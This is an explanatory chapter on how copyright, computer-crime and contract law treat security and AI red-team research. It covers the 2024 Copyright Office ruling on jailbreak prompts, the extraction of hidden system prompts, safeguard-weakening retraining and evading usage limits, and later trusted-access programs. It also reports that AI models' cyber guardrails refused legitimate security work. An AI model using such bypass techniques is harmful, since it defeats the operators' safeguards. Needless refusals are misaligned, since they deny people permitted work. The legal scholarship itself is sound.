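The researcher who suspects the housing office's program might buy one of the office's discarded computers and find an encrypted copy of the program on it. If she decrypts the copy to read how it ranks applicants, she sells nothing and takes no customers from the vendor, so her use of the code may well be fair use, which lets people in the US use copyrighted material without permission for purposes such as criticism and research. She may still have violated Section 1201, because it prohibits bypassing the encryption, regardless of what she does afterwards. Tucker Law's *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) warns clients against assuming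 that fair use alone settles the question.

Courts have disagreed about whether bypassing an access control is illegal when it has no reasonable connection to copyright infringement. In 2004 the Federal Circuit required such a connection in a case about garage-door openers. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. A researcher's legal risk therefore depends partly on where the vendor sues.

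Anyone injured by a violation can sue and claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act instead of proving a loss. Criminal cases are harder to bring because prosecutors must show that the defendant acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence can bring up to five years in prison. The financial-gain requirement makes a professor who publishes a paper an unlikely defendant, but it gives less protection to a tester who lives on bug bounties.

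The law separately bans making or distributing tools designed mainly to bypass such locks. This matters to testers because the most convincing proof of a flaw is often a program that demonstrates it.

Congress included a permanent exception for security testing, but it is narrow. The tester needs permission from the computer's owner or operator and must break no other law. A court also considers whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer. A researcher who owns a voting machine can give herself permission to test it, but telling voters about its flaws may not count as using the results solely for the owner's security. To test a county's voting machine or a company's chatbot, she needs permission from an owner or operator who may not want to know about its flaws.

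Another exception covers encryption research but requires researchers to make a good-faith attempt to get permission first. Courts also look at whether the researcher has training or a job in the field, which would have helped a professor more than the members of L0pht.

### Felten, Sklyarov and Diebold's email

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of record and technology companies, invited the public to try removing the hidden markers it planned to put in digital music. Edward Felten of Princeton, who later helped study Diebold's voting machine, led a team that succeeded. The team gave up the prize money because claiming it meant keeping their methods confidential.

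In April 2001, before Felten's team was to present a paper, an official of the Recording Industry Association of America warned the researchers by letter that publication could expose them to action under the DMCA. They withdrew the paper and then sued for a ruling that they had a right to publish it. The industry replied that it had never intended to sue them. The team presented the work in August, and a judge dismissed the case in November. The threat had delayed the paper by about four months, and no court had decided whether a scientific paper could be an illegal tool.

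FBI agents arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in Las Vegas in July 2001, just after he had spoken at DEF CON about the weak protection of e-books. The charges concerned a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books. Sklyarov had written it for his employer, ElcomSoft, which sold it. Adobe had complained to the FBI but withdrew its support for the prosecution within about a week, after protests. Sklyarov spent three weeks in custody and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft a year later.

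The government charged Sklyarov over a commercial product, so his case is weaker evidence of a danger to research than the timing of his arrest suggests. Researchers still had good reason to notice the timing. That August the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found a serious flaw in Intel's protection for digital video but would not publish it, because he sometimes travelled to the United States and feared the DMCA.

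Diebold used a different part of the same act. In 2003 students at Swarthmore College posted a leaked archive of the company's internal email, in which employees discussed problems with its voting machines. Nobody had bypassed a digital lock to read it. Diebold sent copyright notices under Section 512, which protects an internet provider from liability if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about. Providers therefore have a strong reason to remove material without checking whether the complaint is valid.

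Two of the students and a provider sued Diebold. In 2004 a federal judge ruled that the company had knowingly misrepresented its rights, since no reasonable copyright owner could have thought that copyright protected the emails about technical problems. Diebold paid $125,000. The students won partly because Section 512 penalizes false notices. Section 1201 has no matching penalty for a threatening letter like the one Felten received.

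### Green v. Department of Justice

In 2016 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and the hardware designer Andrew Huang asked a court to strike down Section 1201 as a violation of free speech. Green wanted to study the security of devices and publish a book explaining how he had bypassed their protections. Huang wanted to make a device that could edit protected video.

They argued that the law stopped people from gathering and sharing information even for purposes that copyright allows. They also objected to the exemption process, in which a researcher asks a government official for permission before doing the work. They considered this a prior restraint, a system for approving speech in advance, which American courts seldom tolerate.

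The appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in December 2022 to block the law while the case continued. By then the government had conceded that Green's book would not violate it. It took Green six years and the help of lawyers to learn that he could publish, and the concession covered only his book.

In August 2024 the same court rejected the broader challenge. It treated Section 1201 mainly as a rule about conduct. The law has many legitimate uses against people who break into films and music they haven't paid for, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that it harmed a large amount of protected speech by comparison. The court also held that the exemption process was not a system for licensing speech. Researchers can still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to a particular project, but for most of them the exemptions are a more practical protection.

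### Exemptions that last three years

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain classes of copyrighted work from the ban on bypassing access controls. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommends which exemptions to grant after public comments, hearings and consultation with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. According to the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will "more likely than not" hinder lawful uses over the next three years. The Register also weighs the effects on the availability of works, on research and teaching, and on the market for the works.

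The Librarian granted only two exemptions in the first round, in 2000. Security research gained a small one in 2006, after J. Alex Halderman, then Felten's student, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs left customers' computers open to attack. The exemption covered testing such CDs. Halderman had delayed publishing for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the DMCA, so customers remained exposed without knowing it.

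A much broader exemption in October 2015 let researchers bypass locks on consumer devices, cars and some medical implants to look for security flaws. The rule expressly included voting machines and let research on them begin at once, while work on the other devices had to wait a year. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully and work in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm. They also could not break any other law, including the computer-crime law.

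In 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of devices and the word "controlled" from the exemption, so researchers no longer had to argue about whether a machine was a consumer device or could be tested outside a laboratory. The revised rule also covered computers and networks that researchers did not own, if the owner or operator agreed. In 2021 the Librarian removed a condition under which a researcher who broke an unrelated law could also lose the exemption. She now keeps it, though she can still face a case under the other law.

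Feldman and colleagues had none of this protection when they examined Diebold's machine in 2006. A team that lawfully bought the same machine today could bypass its locks in good faith to look for a way to change votes. It would have to be more careful about sharing the software it used, because the Librarian cannot grant exemptions from the ban on tools, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026).

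### The 2024 request for AI research

The security exemption protects people looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability", but the housing researcher is looking for unfair rankings, which even a secure program can produce. In the 2024 round, supporters of AI research therefore asked the Copyright Office for a new exemption covering trustworthiness research.

The first petition asked only for permission to study bias in generative AI models, which produce text, images and other content. The Hacking Policy Council, whose founding members include Google and the bug bounty company HackerOne, wanted a broader exemption. It and several academics, including Shayne Longpre, proposed allowing research on any computer program on a device where an AI system runs. They wanted to cover research into discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful output. They pointed out that most AI systems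 aren't generative, and that those systems can be biased too.

The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section wrote to the Copyright Office in April 2024 in support of protecting good-faith research into harmful AI output as well as security flaws, even though its work includes prosecuting copyright violations. But the Register had to decide whether Section 1201 was hindering the research, and the department's support for protecting it couldn't settle that question.

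The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out several objections from copyright owners and technology groups. The organisations that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that an exemption for devices with AI would let people open disc players. A coalition of entertainment groups complained that it could cover "any computer under the sun". Others said that AI was too new and that Congress should decide. The opponents also argued that supporters had not identified any lock they needed to bypass, and that companies' terms of service were the real obstacle for researchers.

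Shira Perlmutter, the Register, agreed with much of that last objection. She first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that people use over the internet, such as ChatGPT, because nearly all the evidence concerned them. Researchers who download an open model and run it themselves don't risk having a company close their account over the questions they ask, and they had reported no similar trouble.

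On copyright itself, she was sympathetic and thought the research was probably fair use, if it involved copyrighted works at all. A company's interface and filters are probably copyrighted programs, but nobody had settled whether an AI model is, or whether a person typing questions into a website gains access to one.

The request failed on causation. Supporters had to show that researchers could lawfully do the work if Section 1201 did not prohibit it, and Perlmutter concluded that the companies would still stop them. A company can close an account, change a model mid-study or stop selling access, and a copyright exemption would not prevent any of this. Supporters weakened their own case by citing a paper in which Longpre and colleagues said that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions.

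Their examples had the same problem:

- Gelei Deng and colleagues tested prompts meant to get past chatbots' safeguards, but they left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main study because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. They did not say that fear of Section 1201 had stopped them.
- Midjourney, an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, though the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees. Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a case under Section 1201.

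Supporters also told her that the law had a general chilling effect. She accepted that proving this didn't necessarily require a lawsuit or a threatening letter, but noted that they hadn't named any project that had been abandoned because of Section 1201. Abandoned studies seldom leave a record, but evidence of a chilling effect can sometimes be found. Ferguson had publicly explained why he was withholding his finding, and Halderman could point to a delay of several weeks.

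NTIA supported the exemption. It accepted the researchers' statements that Section 1201 deterred them, apart from the risk of losing their accounts. It also argued that breaking a user agreement may carry a smaller penalty than violating Section 1201, so a researcher might accept the first risk and not the second. This reasonably answers the argument that terms of service would stop the research anyway, but only for researchers who have some reason to think that Section 1201 applies to them. Perlmutter thought that most of them had no such reason.

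### Which techniques bypass a lock

Perlmutter went through the techniques that researchers had described and asked whether each one counted as bypassing a lock on a copyrighted work.

| What the tester does | Perlmutter's view in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban, with a valid login | Outside Section 1201 |
| Spaces out automated questions to stay within a usage limit | Outside |
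| Switches internet addresses to avoid a usage limit | Probably outside, on thin evidence |
| Writes prompts that get a model past its safeguards | Probably outside, but NTIA disagreed about prompts that reveal hidden instructions |
| Retrains a model in a way that weakens its safeguards | Probably outside |
| Breaks into the system that checks logins | Could be a violation |

A login system is a typical access control, so breaking into one could violate Section 1201. But a banned researcher who opens another account logs in with a valid password. Most federal trial courts that had considered the matter held that using valid credentials without permission isn't circumvention. The researcher may have deceived the company and broken its terms, but by that reasoning she hasn't circumvented its access control.

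Usage limits cap how many questions a user can send in a given time. Perlmutter reasoned that they don't control access in the legal sense, because users gain access by limiting their questions, without having to supply anything. Programs that wait longer after each error message are closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to write them.

It was harder to decide whether the law covers safeguards. Perlmutter distinguished filters that screen questions and answers, hidden instructions that a company adds to the user's question, and training that makes a model less likely to give harmful answers. None of these requires a password or similar, and an almost endless variety of questions will get through. They also let through some of what they are supposed to stop. In one study the supporters cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related material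 even when nobody was attacking them.

She added that a jailbreak prompt probably doesn't bypass a safeguard even if the safeguard counts as a lock. As far as the evidence showed, the system processes the prompt like any other and gives an answer that the company didn't want. A prompt ending in a string of seemingly random text came closest to a traditional bypass, but she doubted that it was different enough to matter. Retraining was unlikely to count as a bypass either, partly because users who retrain a model for innocent purposes can weaken its safeguards by accident.

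NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and usage limits but thought that one kind of jailbreak could violate the law. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions and train it not to reveal them. NTIA argued that a researcher whose prompt makes the model reveal these instructions has bypassed a measure that restricted access to them. Perlmutter replied that the law was unlikely to cover jailbreaking as the researchers had described it.

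NTIA has the stronger argument here. An insult written by a jailbroken model didn't exist beforehand, so no access control was protecting it. The hidden instructions did exist, and the company was trying to keep users from reading them. The company would still have to show that the instructions were original enough for copyright and that training a model not to reveal them counts as an access control. Similar questions could arise about the researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce its training data. Some of that data was presumably copyrighted, though OpenAI usually wouldn't own the copyrights.

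### A refusal that supporters half welcomed

The Librarian followed the recommendation in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) led with the refusal, but in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, allies of the Hacking Policy Council wrote that AI red-teamers had "cause to celebrate" because the Office had clarified that common research techniques do not violate Section 1201. The council had repeatedly asked for this clarification.

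A conclusion that Section 1201 doesn't apply to jailbreak prompts would in some respects be more useful than an exemption. It would cover everyone's prompts, including those of people who wouldn't qualify as researchers, and it wouldn't expire. Perlmutter worried that an exemption could backfire by implying that people outside it were breaking the law when they probably weren't.

But an exemption is a regulation that a researcher can rely on in court, whereas Perlmutter's opinion about what the law covers doesn't bind a judge. The U.S. Copyright Office also qualified most of that opinion with phrases such as "on this record". "Do not violate" is therefore a little too confident. A lawyer could tell a client that a case over ordinary jailbreak prompts would probably fail, but that advice, though useful, may not satisfy a cautious university.

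NTIA also suggested reading the existing security exemption to cover some AI research. It argued that a biased or discriminatory answer might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability", since correcting it could make the system safer. That reading might have helped the housing researcher with her second-hand computer. Perlmutter declined to adopt it, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand the security exemption. She also noted that the exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, and people testing a company's chatbot without the company's consent have neither.

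NTIA would have dropped that requirement for AI research. Perlmutter said she would have "significant reservations" about letting people bypass locks on servers they have no legal right to use. She thought the cost of answering millions of questions might affect a company's ability to offer free or cheap services. Researchers might therefore not win an exemption next time even with better evidence of a chilling effect. She did say that trustworthiness research was valuable and that Congress could deal with policy concerns the Librarian had no power to address.

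### The 2027 proceeding

Petitions for the next round closed on 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office published a proposed rule on 28 October. The Office grouped the contested requests into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Supporters have to make their full case in their first comments, because the Office won't accept new issues or evidence in the replies. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, and any new ones would start at the same time.

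Gayed (2026) reports in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* that the Office intends to renew the security-research exemption in its current form. He counts 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, up from 11 in the previous round. He mentions six of the ten resulting classes: captions, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None of the six is for research on AI systems.

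The proposed rule does discuss AI, in response to publishers' comments on an exemption that lets academic researchers at nonprofit institutions bypass locks on books and films to analyse them in bulk. The Office replied that this exemption also permits bypassing locks to assemble training data for AI models. A university team that meets the exemption's conditions can therefore unlock e-books to build a model. Researchers who want to test a company's model for bias, however, have only the Office's opinion that they probably don't need an exemption.

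Researchers can't count on the security exemption being renewed in later rounds. Since 2018 the Office has quickly renewed exemptions that nobody seriously opposes, but this time it refused to do so for medical-device repair. Philips and a device makers' trade group had opposed the renewal, the latter with sworn statements from company executives. Repairers must now argue their whole case again, even though a federal appeals court had just upheld the exemption, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* describes. A voting-machine maker with new evidence could oppose renewal of the security research exemption in the same way in 2029.

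The timetable is also slow for a field in which companies release several models a year. If none of the other four classes covers AI trustworthiness research, supporters will have to petition again in the next round, and an exemption could not take effect before October 2030 unless Congress acted first.

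## Computer-crime law, terms of service and closed accounts

Perlmutter refused the AI exemption largely because she thought something other than copyright law was stopping the researchers. A prosecutor can bring charges under computer-crime law, and a company can sue over its terms of service or close the tester's account. Account closure is much more likely than prosecution, because American prosecutors rarely charge careful researchers and an AI company can close an account in seconds without going to court.

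### Access without authorization

The main American computer-crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984. The law professor Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, calls it the most important federal law against hacking, viruses and ransomware. He also notes that its language is broad and that private parties can sue under it.

Testers worry about the offence, under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, of obtaining information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding "authorized access". The act covers practically every computer connected to the internet, and since 2020 it has expressly covered voting systems, even those that never go online. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or took information worth more than $5,000.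 Someone who loses at least $5,000 through a violation can usually sue.

Congress never defined "without authorization". A stranger who guesses your password clearly lacks authorization. But nearly every website has written rules, and if breaking one ends a visitor's permission, a company can create federal crimes by editing its terms of service.

Courts spent years without settling whether collecting data from an unprotected web page is a crime. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and a friend collected more than 100,000 email addresses of iPad owners from an AT&T website that gave them out without asking for a password. Auernheimer, who had a reputation for harassing people online, helped get the addresses to the news site Gawker, and a court sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, and it did not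 decide whether collecting the addresses was a crime.

### Fake job seekers and a police sergeant

In 2016 several academics, including Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan, sued the government over the CFAA before doing research that might violate it. Some of them wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms prohibited false accounts, so the researchers feared prosecution.

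A federal judge in Washington, John Bates, ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* in March 2020 that the researchers' plan wouldn't violate the act. He reasoned that anyone could open an account on these sites, so the terms of service governed how people used them, and breaking those terms wasn't access without authorization. He warned that the opposite rule would risk turning each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". Since the researchers faced no prosecution under his reading, he dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected their work, and his ruling didn't bind other judges.

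The Supreme Court took up the act the next year in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a former police sergeant, had searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work.

The court ruled 6–3 that Van Buren hadn't violated the CFAA. A person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was entitled to use the database, so his bad reason for using it didn't matter under this law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot get into a system or an area within it, as SCOTUSblog explains. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought that permission is normally limited to a purpose,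 just as a valet may take your car to park it but not for a joyride.

Barrett's reading protects a good deal of outside testing. Under it, the housing researcher's access is authorized when she submits made-up applicants through the office's public form, even if the form's terms forbid false names, but not when she uses a caseworker's leaked password to read the database.

In a footnote, the court left open whether only technical barriers close a gate or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. An analysis in Lawfare concludes that violating terms of service isn't a crime under the act, but calls the footnote somewhat disappointing. *Van Buren* therefore makes a prosecution over terms of service much less likely to succeed, but doesn't quite rule it out.

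A direct order to stay away is riskier to ignore. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures had acted without authorization when it kept collecting data from Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. The Supreme Court didn't overrule that decision. Perlmutter thought that an AI researcher who opened a second account after a ban fell outside Section 1201, but a company could argue under the CFAA that the ban had ended the researcher's authorization.

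### The Justice Department's promise

On 19 May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer only to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and must work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone. She must also use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of that kind of device or service, or of the people who use it. Finding a flaw in order to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

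Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any case under the act. If the section advises against charges, they must inform the deputy attorney general and sometimes get the deputy's approval. This should make it harder for an inexperienced or ambitious prosecutor to bring a bad case alone.

A test for bias fits this definition no better than it fits the copyright exemption for security research. An unfair ranking isn't obviously a "security flaw or vulnerability", and neither is a chatbot's tendency to give girls worse career advice than boys. A defence lawyer could argue that such faults affect users' safety, but the definition mentions safety only in connection with how the researcher uses the results, and it still requires her to have been looking for a security flaw.

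However, the same policy protects most bias testers in another way. It lists several acts that aren't enough for federal charges by themselves, including "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites". This is almost exactly what the *Sandvig* researchers wanted to do. The gap affects testers who need to do more than breach the terms, for example by reaching records that an ordinary user can't see, or by continuing after the company has told them in writing to stop.

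*Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, the chapter on these cases in the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, describes the charging policy as guidance for government attorneys. The policy isn't a law, so a later attorney general could withdraw it without asking Congress. The department's 2024 letter to the Copyright Office supporting AI research didn't change the policy.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that the policy also does nothing about private lawsuits under the act or about state hacking laws, some of which are even broader. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* also questions how much the department's practice will change, since the department had already claimed to have no interest in prosecuting such research.

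State law matters too, as a Missouri case showed. In October 2021, Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, noticed that a state education website was sending teachers' Social Security numbers to every visitor's browser, hidden in the page's code. He told the state and held his story until officials had removed the pages. Governor Mike Parson called him a hacker and demanded a criminal investigation. Four months later, a county prosecutor declined to charge him. The federal policy did not exist yet, and it would not have protected him from a state investigation.

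### A password in a German program

Section 202a of the German criminal code makes it a crime to gain unauthorised access to data by overcoming its security, if the data is specially secured and not intended for the person who accesses it. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence requires neither damage nor a bad motive, so a researcher who immediately reports what she found may still have committed it.

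Section 202c, added in 2007, also punishes preparing such an offence by making, obtaining or distributing passwords or programs for it. German security researchers feared that this would make their ordinary tools illegal. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the section covers a program only if its maker intended it for crime, not merely because somebody could misuse it.

The best-known recent conviction concerns Modern Solution, a company whose software connects retailers to online marketplaces. In 2021 a freelance programmer investigating a fault for one of its customers found that the software contained a password to a database on the company's server. The database held data on about 700,000 people, including other retailers' customers. He reported the problem to the company, and a blogger who covers online retail published the story. Police later searched the programmer's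 home and took his equipment.

The local court in Jülich at first refused to open a trial, doubting that the data had been specially secured. The regional court in Aachen disagreed and sent the case back. In January 2024 the Jülich court convicted him under Section 202a and fined him €3,000. The Aachen court rejected his appeal that November, and the higher regional court in Cologne left the conviction in place in 2025.

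The defence argued that a password anyone with the program could find was no real protection. The courts held that it was enough that the password existed and the defendant had used it. That reading isn't unreasonable, since finding a password easily doesn't give someone permission to use it. But he was working on a problem for his own customer, and Modern Solution had used the same password for all its customers. The retailers' customers were surely better off after he reported it.

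His access might also have been unauthorized under US law, because the password let him into data that wasn't his client's. German prosecutors had no instruction similar to the 2022 policy, which would have given an American prosecutor a reason not to charge him if he had acted in good faith and taken care to avoid harm.

Under the German rule, researchers can face less legal risk when a system's security is worse. Prosecutors dropped the case against Lilith Wittmann because the CDU's campaign app hadn't protected the data she reached, so she had no security to overcome. If the party had added a weak password, she might have faced much greater legal risk.

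### What a contract adds

Even when computer-crime law allows a test, the company's contract may forbid it. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the data firm hiQ probably didn't violate the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. hiQ was a business, but the same breach-of-contract argument would also work against a research group.

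Many software contracts also forbid reverse engineering, the method Matthews and her colleagues used on the DNA-testing program. In 2003 the Federal Circuit enforced such a ban in *Bowers v. Baystate*, even though copyright law might have allowed the reverse engineering. But courts don't enforce every restriction. The same year, a New York judge ruled against the maker of McAfee antivirus software over a notice that prohibited customers from publishing reviews without the company's consent.

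A company that sues for breach of contract normally has to show what the breach cost it. X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, had trouble doing this after it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023. The centre had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the centre had broken the platform's terms of service by collecting posts, and had used another organisation's login to access data held by a social-media analysis firm. X sought millions of dollars for lost advertising.

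In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case and wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He reasoned that advertisers had left because of what the reports said, and that X couldn't use a contract claim to recover that loss while avoiding the stricter rules for defamation. The CFAA claim failed because X hadn't described the sort of technological harm the act covers. X appealed. The ruling is encouraging for anyone whose findings embarrass a company, but many researchers don't have the eight months and team of lawyers that the centre needed to get it.

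A company's accusation can worry people even if the company doesn't sue. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and presented examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products, using tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that broke the company's terms. The newspaper's lawyer replied that the *Times* had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

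OpenAI's arguments for dismissing the lawsuit mostly concerned time limits and the scope of the copyright claims, and it filed no claim under the CFAA. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore overstates the case when it says that OpenAI sought dismissal on the allegation of hacking. Still, a major AI company had publicly used the word "hack" for typing questions into a chatbot, which a newspaper with a legal department can ignore more easily than a doctoral student can.

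Closing an account is much simpler than suing. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Their volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook said its privacy commitments to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. An FTC official replied that the commitments didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

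### What AI companies' rules allowed

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven AI companies. All seven prohibited uses that safety researchers need to try, such as getting a model to produce hate speech. The companies differed in what they promised researchers and in what they told users who had broken the rules.

| Company | Legal protection for research | Explained how it enforced its rules | Offered an appeal |
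|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some model-safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Security only | No | No |
| Cohere | None, but allowed stress tests if users reported the results | No | No |
| Google | None | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

OpenAI added the protection for model-safety research in response to an early draft of the paper, which suggests that publicly comparing companies' policies can get a company to change its own with little effort. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope of the new protection was still unclear. They emailed OpenAI to ask how its rules applied to research and got no reply.

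"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check whether the companies had good reasons. It does describe the case of Reid Southen. Midjourney later added a warning to its terms that if users knowingly infringe copyright and this costs the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

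The comparison covers companies' written rules, which may differ from what the companies did. For example, OpenAI's rules were strict, but Longpre and colleagues observed that it often enforced them laxly. The comparison is also nearly three years old, a long time in this industry.

The rules on safeguards remained restrictive afterwards. By 2025 OpenAI's terms forbade users to bypass its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking its models to get harmful output unless the company had authorized it beforehand. Google said it might make exceptions to its rules for scientific or educational purposes, among others. A researcher could get permission from Anthropic or perhaps an exception from Google, but the company whose product she wanted to criticise would decide.

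### Vetted users and lost access in 2026

By 2026 the argument had widened to include people who use AI models to test other software, as well as people who test the models themselves. A model that is good at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so companies reserve some of these abilities for members of their trusted-access programs.

In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, its announcement of one such program, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might interfere with legitimate security work while it was still adjusting them. Some partners did complain about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), which reported in April that OpenAI was offering vetted users a more permissive model. Fouad Matin, a cybersecurity researcher at the company, said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, but OpenAI had itself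 chosen the security vendors, organisations and researchers who were the first users.

Complaints grew over the summer. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reported that the guardrails were hindering both defenders and people who research attack methods. Alex Stamos partly blamed the government, saying White House restrictions had made the models harder to use for defence, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

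Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) described some researchers switching to open models, including Chinese ones, that they could run on their own computers. These models require no account that a company could close. But American companies with safeguards and monitoring can no longer see what those users are doing, and attackers may be among those who switch.

None of these reports measured how many legitimate requests the companies blocked, and the people complaining stood to gain from looser rules. The companies also had reason to be cautious. OpenAI had rated Astra's cybersecurity abilities "Critical", a level none of its earlier models had reached, when it announced in September that it would limit the model's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that such models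 can find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities.

OpenAI now calls its program Daybreak. Individuals can apply for the Daybreak Blue tier, while a higher tier, Daybreak Red, gives approved organisations more access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass a government ID check. They must also sign in with a physical security key, a requirement that OpenAI planned to introduce on 1 September 2026 but later delayed until 1 October for existing users. These are sensible precautions against stolen accounts, but they exclude anyone who needs to stay anonymous. The members of L0pht, who gave the US Senate only their hacker names, would have had to identify themselves to a company whose products they might want to criticise.

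Members of the trusted-access program may use it only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They can use it on a voting machine they have bought, but not on a city's live website without the city's consent. Such a program is therefore little help with much of the testing that makers and officials don't want.

Approved users can also lose their access. On 19 August people began reporting in an OpenAI forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that their Daybreak Blue access had vanished without warning. One had completed verification eight days earlier, and another had used the program for more than a month. According to a notice in the thread, apparently from OpenAI, the cause was a "technical issue" that had affected a limited number of users, who were asked to verify their identities again.

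This made things worse for several of them, who wrote that the new check rejected them. One said that after three failed attempts the website wouldn't let him try again. Another said support staff had confirmed the technical issue but told him they couldn't restore his old approval or change the new result.

OpenAI has since apologised. Its help page says it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, adding "This was our error". This suggests that the faulty process may have approved people without checking them properly. If so, OpenAI had good reason to check them again, but not to leave them uncertain. The page also says that reapplying doesn't guarantee approval, that support can't override a decision, and that staff won't give details of the checks behind it.

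The forum can't show how many researchers lost access or whether all of them were eligible. People whose second check went smoothly had little reason to post. The thread is better evidence about the appeals process, because several users independently describe getting stuck at the same point. Another post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, comes from someone who claims to work in security at a large company. He wrote that Anthropic's program had accepted him immediately, while OpenAI's kept rejecting him, and that support had no way to escalate his case.

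A researcher who loses access to a model she was using as a tool can often switch to another. If she was testing the model itself, she has no substitute, because studying another company's chatbot can't show how ChatGPT treats its users.

### Does the law deter testing?

In the best-known survey on the subject, published in December 2016, a working group convened by NTIA asked more than 400 security researchers how they dealt with flaws. About 92% said they generally practised some form of coordinated disclosure, and 60% gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw.

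The 60% figure comes from a question about what researchers might do with a flaw after finding it, so it doesn't measure how many had abandoned a study or been threatened by a company. A researcher who is afraid of the company might keep quiet, but she might also publish anonymously or go straight to a journalist. If she did either, the public would still learn of the flaw, but the company would lose its chance to fix it first because of the legal threat.

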